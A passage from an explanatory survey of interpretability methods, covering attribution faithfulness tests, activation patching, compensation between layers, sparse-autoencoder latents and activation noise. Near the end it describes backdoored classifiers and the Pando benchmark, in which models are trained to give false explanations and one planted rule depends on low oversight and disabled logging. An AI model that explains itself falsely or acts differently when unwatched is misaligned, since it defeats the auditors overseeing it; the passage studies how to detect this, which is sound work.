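- **Deletion curve:** remove the parts in order of their scores and record how fast the output falls. One summary is the average fall, (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without its top k parts)], for k = 0 to L.
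- **Insertion curve:** start from an uninformative input, such as a blurred photograph, and restore the parts in the same order. The output should rise quickly.
- **Comprehensiveness:** remove the top parts all at once. A large fall is good.
- **Sufficiency:** keep only the top parts. A small fall is good.
- **Infidelity:** compare the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs.

Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in 2019. For scores φ and a random change I that turns the input x into x − I, it is

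INFD = E[(φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²].

The product φ·I is the predicted fall in output, and the expression in square brackets is the observed one. Lower is better.

Shanklin and colleagues show that these measures can prefer different explanations of the same prediction. Their example has four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The deletion and insertion scores in the table follow from the example's outputs, and the other three measures come from their paper. Infidelity is averaged over removals of one feature at a time, and "top two" means the two features with the highest scores.

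| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Fall when keeping top two (low is good) | Fall when removing top two (high is good) | Average fall in deletion (high is good) | Average output in insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 | **13.2** | 8.0 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 11.6 | **9.2** |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** | 12.2 | 8.6 |

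Each explanation scores best on at least one measure. Removing features 3 and 4 together does more damage than removing any other pair, although each matters little alone. The model isn't erratic, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

### Grading an explanation with its own perturbation

The explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of 0, the best possible value, because its scores are the drops in the model's output when one feature is removed at a time, and the test removes features in the same way. Any occlusion map would get an infidelity of 0 on this test, for any model. The result shows only that the subtraction was done correctly, not how the model responds to other changes.

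The ranking of two explanation methods can reverse under a different test, so someone could choose the test to favor either method. For the AND model at (1, 1), occlusion gives scores of (1, 1) and Shapley values are (½, ½). Removing one input lowers the output by 1, so the infidelity over single removals is 0 for occlusion and ¼ for Shapley values. Removing both inputs also lowers the output by 1. The occlusion scores predict a fall of 2 and the Shapley values predict a fall of 1, so the infidelity for this test is 1 for occlusion and 0 for Shapley values.

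Published evaluations often have a milder form of this problem. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computed SHAP values for sentiment classifiers by masking words, then measured faithfulness by masking the five words with the largest values and recording how far the classifier's confidence fell. This fairly tests whether masking those words matters, but it would favour SHAP over a method that wasn't built on masking. If the classifier reacts oddly to masks, that reaction also affects both the explanation and its faithfulness score.

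Testing a ranking of words with another kind of change, such as replacing words with plausible alternatives instead of masking them, shows whether the ranking depends on the mask. A poor result would still be hard to interpret, because replacing a word tests a different claim from removing it. Retraining the model on the altered inputs, as in ROAR, makes them resemble its training data, but the explanation is then tested on a different model from the one it explains.

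### Should similar inputs get similar explanations?

Another common test checks whether an explanation stays the same when the input barely changes. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that a small change to the pixels can have a large effect on the model. In one example, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to an image made the network misclassify about half of the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. When the network's answer changes, a faithful explanation may have to change too, so it would be unfair to blame the attribution method for the difference.

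They propose comparing only inputs that the model itself treats alike. Another input x̃ counts as similar to x if

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ,

where F is the score of the predicted class. The measure is the average distance between the two explanations, E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖, over such inputs, so lower values mean greater robustness. To find them, the researchers train a small image generator for each photograph, with a penalty that keeps the predicted class the same and its score close to the original.

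This removes one source of unfairness, but a model can reach the same output for different reasons. The function min(x₁, x₂) gives 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1). These inputs are very similar, yet the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second, and both are correct. A method that gave every input the scores (½, ½) would get a perfect result. The experiments also used a large δ to cover more of the similar inputs, which makes the condition on the output less strict.

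Sakib and colleagues' stability score rests on a stronger assumption, that texts with the same label should get similar explanations. It measures how closely SHAP values match between such texts. But one positive film review may praise the acting and another the music. The researchers acknowledge that the score also reflects noise in SHAP itself, so a low value might come from the classifier, the explainer or the variety of the reviews.

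Kiourti and colleagues point out another source of bias. One existing robustness measure came with an attribution method designed to optimise it, so that method can be expected to rank first whenever researchers use the measure.

### Matching the test to the claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that there is no single correct measure of faithfulness, because a list of scores can be interpreted as different claims about the model. It could mean that the top features are enough to support the prediction, that the prediction depends on them, or that the scores predict the effect of each change to the input. An evaluator has to decide which claim to test, which changed inputs are relevant to it, and how to combine the results, and should justify those decisions by how people will use the explanation.

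They apply this to a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing the reasons in rejection letters. The procedure ranks factors by their Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the loan rather than approved it, and should help the applicant qualify. Both purposes favour a reference applicant who only just qualifies. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this choice, but their example uses a much stronger applicant, who is at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every feature.

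The purpose of the letter doesn't settle how to treat joint effects. Shapley values avoid counting the joint penalty of 4 twice, which makes sense if the letter is meant to divide responsibility for the refusal. But if the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the Shapley-based letter, which names delinquency and inquiries, gives the applicant no reason to check the entry whose correction would help most. The lender could check this by correcting the entry and running the model again.

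## How do changed inputs show which internal signals matter?

Attribution scores connect a change in the input to a change in the output, but they don't show which parts of the network carry the effect. To find those parts, a researcher can change the input, record the activations before and after, and copy activations from one run into the other.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A language model that knows both landmarks continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A unit with the same activation in both runs can't account for the difference between the answers, though the model may need that unit to produce both of them.

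A unit whose activation does change may still be irrelevant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with one input x and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The inputs 1 and 5 give activations of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The first and third units, h₁ and h₃, change by the same amount, but only h₃ affects the output. The second unit, h₂, could affect the output, but it is always zero. Comparing activations therefore rules out h₂ as the carrier of the difference, but it doesn't distinguish between h₁ and h₃.

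Real pairs also usually differ in more than one way. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, for example, differ in age and material as well as location. Averaging over many pairs of landmarks reduces such accidental differences, but it doesn't show which of the remaining differences the model uses.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests this by moving activations between runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

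1. **Clean run:** run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. **Patched run:** run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that helps to produce that answer. The researcher repeats the third run for each component being tested. In a transformer, these components can be attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing them all takes 146 runs per pair, including the first two. Unlike amnesic probing, which deletes a property from the activations, patching replaces one value with another that the model produced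 on a real input.

A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The normalised effect of a patch is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. The table uses invented numbers for three components. The last column applies the same formula to the probability of "Paris", assuming that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers.

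| Component | Logit difference after patching | Normalised effect | Effect using probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −5 | −0.125 | −0.01 |

Component C works against the right answer, but its effect almost disappears when measured by probability, because the probability of "Paris" is already below 2% in the corrupted run and can hardly fall further. Zhang and Nanda found a real case of this in GPT-2 small. A head known to suppress the correct answer looked like most other heads when they measured probability, but stood out when they measured the logit difference. The logit difference also ignores any component that raises the scores of both answers equally.

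Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, can give different results. Suppose two hidden units hold the inputs a and b of the earlier toy models, with (1, 1) as the clean input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one. In the OR model, restoring one clean unit in the corrupted run restores the whole output, but corrupting one unit in the clean run changes nothing. In the AND model, restoring one unit changes nothing, but corrupting one removes the whole output. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run therefore tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on it.

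### Noise or a swapped word

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt with noise instead of swapping in another landmark. In an influential 2022 study, Kevin Meng and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's name and concluded that models recall facts mainly in the MLPs of their early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped words on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was only a half to a fifth as high with swapped words.

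The height of the peak also depended on the number of layers patched together. In the original noise set-up, patching three to ten neighbouring MLPs at once gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. Such a result describes the whole group of layers and can make a single layer look more important than it is.

To see why noise and swaps give different results, the researchers turned to a better-understood task. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to", and should answer "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found heads that copy the answer from the sentence, and other heads that steer them away from the repeated name. On ordinary sentences, the copying heads gave the correct name an average attention of 0.58. When noise hid the second "John", they split their attention almost evenly between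 the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When the researchers replaced that "John" with "Mary", the heads behaved normally and attended to the new correct answer, "John".

They then restored the clean activations of the steering heads, which fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had evidently disrupted other parts of the process too. Grey squares in photographs cause the same problem. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words whenever a suitable replacement exists, though they don't dismiss all results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swaps gave the sharper peaks.

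Patching can't detect anything that the two prompts share. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are famous buildings, so swapping them won't reveal a component that recognises famous buildings, even if the model needs it to recall the city. The results also depend on which word is changed. Changing the second "John" led patching to miss most of the three copying heads, but changing the first two names revealed all of them with almost every variant of the method.

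### Backup routes

A patch or an ablation (switching a component off) can have little effect because other parts of the network compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared two measures of a layer's importance:

- **Direct effect:** how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed.
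- **Total effect:** how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. Some later MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the top answer, reduced it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the score would lower the score by only about 0.6.

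The OR model's second input is always present, whereas these later layers change what they do when a layer is missing. Nobody knows why a model would learn this. Some researchers had suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but this model was trained without it.

A small total effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant in an ordinary run, because other components may compensate when it is changed. The direct effect avoids this compensation but leaves out everything the component normally does by influencing later layers. Reporting both effects at least shows when they disagree.

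Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to add vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such pattern on average. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

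Patrawala and colleagues interpret this pattern as layers adding candidate features and later layers removing some of them. If so, a contrast pair may show a large difference at one layer that the next layer partly removes. They suggest that this also helps explain why descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents are often vague, and why researchers have to amplify a latent so strongly to steer a model. But the pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the results on the "Mary and John" task.

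### Routes that only a patch opens

Patching can also make an irrelevant signal look important. Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component, because the component may carry several kinds of information. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h + ((h′ − h)·v) v,

where h comes from the run being patched and h′ from the other run.

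In the three-unit network, the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first two units. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along this direction changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃, which carries the signal. The first unit differs between the inputs but has no influence on the output. Patching along v uses that difference to change the second unit, which does influence the output but normally stays constant. No input can produce the resulting combination of activations.

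Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, where the correct answer depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used gradient descent to find one direction in a layer's MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. Patching either direction makes the model answer as if the names were in the other order. MLPs are prone to this problem because many directions in their hidden activations have no effect on their output. Here the MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect.

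The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
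| The same, without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model answer correctly, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference for the correct answer. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. They conclude that the patch had activated a normally dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream did not lose most of its effect in the same test.

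In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that such directions are simply facts about how the network represents information. They also argue that a good direction can fail the test. In the three-unit network, the part of h₃'s direction that influences the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

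That result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output to 5. But the misleading direction also passes the test, because its effective part points the same way, so the test can't distinguish good from bad directions in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since a different choice of coordinates would swap the two directions' roles. In a real transformer, the same change of coordinates would require mixing the activations of separate components.

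Wu and colleagues also raise two stronger objections. The first is that the direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches of this strength could together change the answer. The second objection concerns the dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues also report in factual recall. They fitted each direction there to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only force one particular answer.

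The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found a direction in the residual stream that flipped most answers, and they found almost nothing in the MLP. It is useful to patch the whole component as well as the direction, because if only the direction has an effect, the model may not use that route in ordinary runs.

### Underspecified and overdetermined explanations

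*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies different problems for predictive methods and for causal methods, which intervene. Predictive methods suffer from underspecification, meaning that many explanations fit the same records equally well, as with the toy models y = a and y = b, which agree on all the data. The problem for causal methods is overdetermination, meaning that the network has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who searches for one will find one, but another researcher may find a different one with equally good evidence.

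For underspecification, the paper recommends restricting the explanations a method may return, for example by preferring simpler ones. For overdetermination, it recommends more varied and targeted interventions. Switching off both inputs of the OR model at once is a simple example.

The paper classes input attribution as a predictive method, although most attribution methods perturb the input. Overdetermination can affect these methods too, as in the OR model, where the two inputs are themselves redundant. Patching can also be underspecified if the prompts are too similar to distinguish two mechanisms. A researcher who uses contrast pairs and patching together may therefore need remedies for both problems.

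### What activates a latent and what the latent does

Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents cover what activates the latents, but not how they affect the output. Descriptions of neurons have the same gap. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, which found that activations strongly correlated with a concept could have little or no effect on tasks that use the concept.

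*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measures both the activity of latents in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task and the effects of perturbing them. It proposes five stages: decide in advance what would count as evidence, extract candidate latents, intervene on them, change the prompts, and test the latents as monitors. An autoencoder with 1,024 latents, trained on 2,000 sentences of this type, had at least one latent for each of 16 names that was much more active when the name was the answer than when it was the repeated name.

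Munigety then switched off ten of these latents one at a time. The effect of switching off a latent is the resulting fall in the logit difference. Selectivity here is a latent's average activation when its name is the answer, divided by its average activation when that name is repeated.

| Latent's name | Selectivity | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
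| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The most selective latents did not have the largest effects. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, but with only ten latents, that could easily be chance. The paper states that the three most selective latents (Sid, Adam and Mary) had the three smallest effects, but Dan, which is not one of the three, had a smaller effect than Adam. In a later experiment on similar sentences, the paper gives effects of 0.85 for Sid, 0.78 for Adam and 0.92 for Mary. Substituting these values changes the correlation to about −0.07. The data therefore give no good reason to think that selective latents have *weaker* effects, but they do show that selectivity is a poor guide to which latents matter most.

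A latent's ratio is also unlikely to be closely related to the effect of switching it off, because the ratio becomes very large when the latent is almost inactive for the repeated name, however strongly it activates when its name is the answer. The effect of switching it off depends on how strongly it is active and on how later layers respond to it.

Switching off 15 name latents together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. The model apparently has other ways to identify the name, although the test couldn't distinguish existing redundancy from later compensation.

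Rewording the prompts gave clearer evidence that a latent can fire strongly and still have little effect on the model's answer. In sentences of the form "it was John who handed a pen to", the ten latents still fired strongly for their names, but the average effect of switching one off fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The effect for Sid's latent fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The latents still worked as monitors, perfectly separating prompts in which their name was the answer from prompts without the name, but they were much less useful for changing the model's answers. By contrast, the effect of patching the main copying head hardly changed, going from 1.02 on the original sentences to 0.96.

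### Noise inside the network

Patching replaces an activation with one from another input. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise to the activations while holding the input and the weights fixed. At each layer, they replace the activation a with

ã = a + σξ,

where ξ is Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. They run the network many times and count how often it predicts each class.

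With little noise, the result depends on the input. A typical photograph of a horse keeps its label, while an unusual one is soon labeled "bird" or "airplane". The researchers define an image's escape noise as the smallest σ at which the network gives its original prediction in at most half of the runs. Average escape noise fell steadily as they trained networks on larger shares of random labels, whereas noise added to the input or the weights showed no consistent trend.

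Strong enough noise overrides the input. Suppose an input favours class B by 2 points and a noise pattern of strength σ favours class A by 0.5σ points. The network predicts B when σ is below 4 and A when it is above 4. With the same noise pattern, it predicts A for any other input too once σ is large enough. The predictions then reflect the network's biases. In networks with a backdoor (a hidden trigger, planted in the training data, that forces a chosen label), these predictions were concentrated on the attacker's label.

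Ren and colleagues argue that perturbing inputs is a special case of perturbing activations. If an input x changes by ε, the activations at a layer change by

Δ = a(x + ε) − a(x).

Adding Δ directly to that layer has the same effect on everything after it. But many changes to the activations can't be produced by changing the input. In the three-unit network, h₂ is zero for every input, but noise inside the network can make it nonzero.

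The argument is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that perturbing activations reveals more about ordinary behaviour. The extra activations it produces include those that switch on the dormant routes that made patching results misleading. These activations can help researchers find a backdoor, which should stay inactive on ordinary inputs. To explain why a network labelled a particular photograph "horse", a researcher would still have to check that similar activations occur on real photographs.

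One experiment suggests that noise inside the network can reveal something about what the network learned from its data. The researchers removed all images of one class and gave that class's label to a random half of the images in another class, so the two labels described the same kind of picture. As they increased the noise inside the network, predictions moved steadily from one label to the other. Noise in the inputs or weights produced no consistent shift.

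### Ten queries and a planted rule

It's hard to know whether any of these internal tools improves on asking the model questions, because nobody knows the true explanation of a real model's behaviour. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues therefore planted known rules in 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B. Each copy received a description with ten fields and answered yes or no according to a decision tree that used one to four of them. One rule gave "yes" if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

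The researchers trained some copies of the model to explain their answers truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some to give no explanation. A language model acting as the auditor received ten random inputs with a copy's answers and, in most conditions, one extra kind of information. It then wrote a rule, which a second language model used to predict the copy's answers to 90 other inputs. The table shows the accuracy of these predictions in per cent, with margins of about 2 points either way.

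| Information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Plus sparse-autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Tree search on the ten answers | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

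Asking for explanations worked best when the explanations were true. When they were false or absent, the most useful extra information came from relevance patching, a gradient-based method that scores each field's contribution to the answer. With three queries, relevance patching improved on the answers alone by about 10 points, and this advantage shrank with more queries. The logit lens and the latents did not reliably help.

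Zhong and colleagues attributed the difference to what the scores measure. For relevance patching, whether a field was in the rule explained 56% of the variation in its score, while the field's identity explained only 3%. For the logit lens, those figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens scores mostly showed that the model represented a field such as "colour", whether or not colour affected the decision.

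The tree search in the last row is a reason to be cautious about the size of these gains. It used only the same ten answers and the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, with no internal information, and did about as well as gradients. Gradients may therefore have helped partly by making up for the auditor's imperfect use of the answers. The results for latents might also have been better if the researchers had trained new autoencoders on the altered models instead of using existing ones.

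*Pando* also draws its ten inputs at random, so it doesn't test how well an auditor could do by choosing them. An auditor could query one input and then change each of its ten fields separately, for eleven queries in total. This would show which single changes alter the answer for that input but, like occlusion, would miss fields that matter only when others change too.
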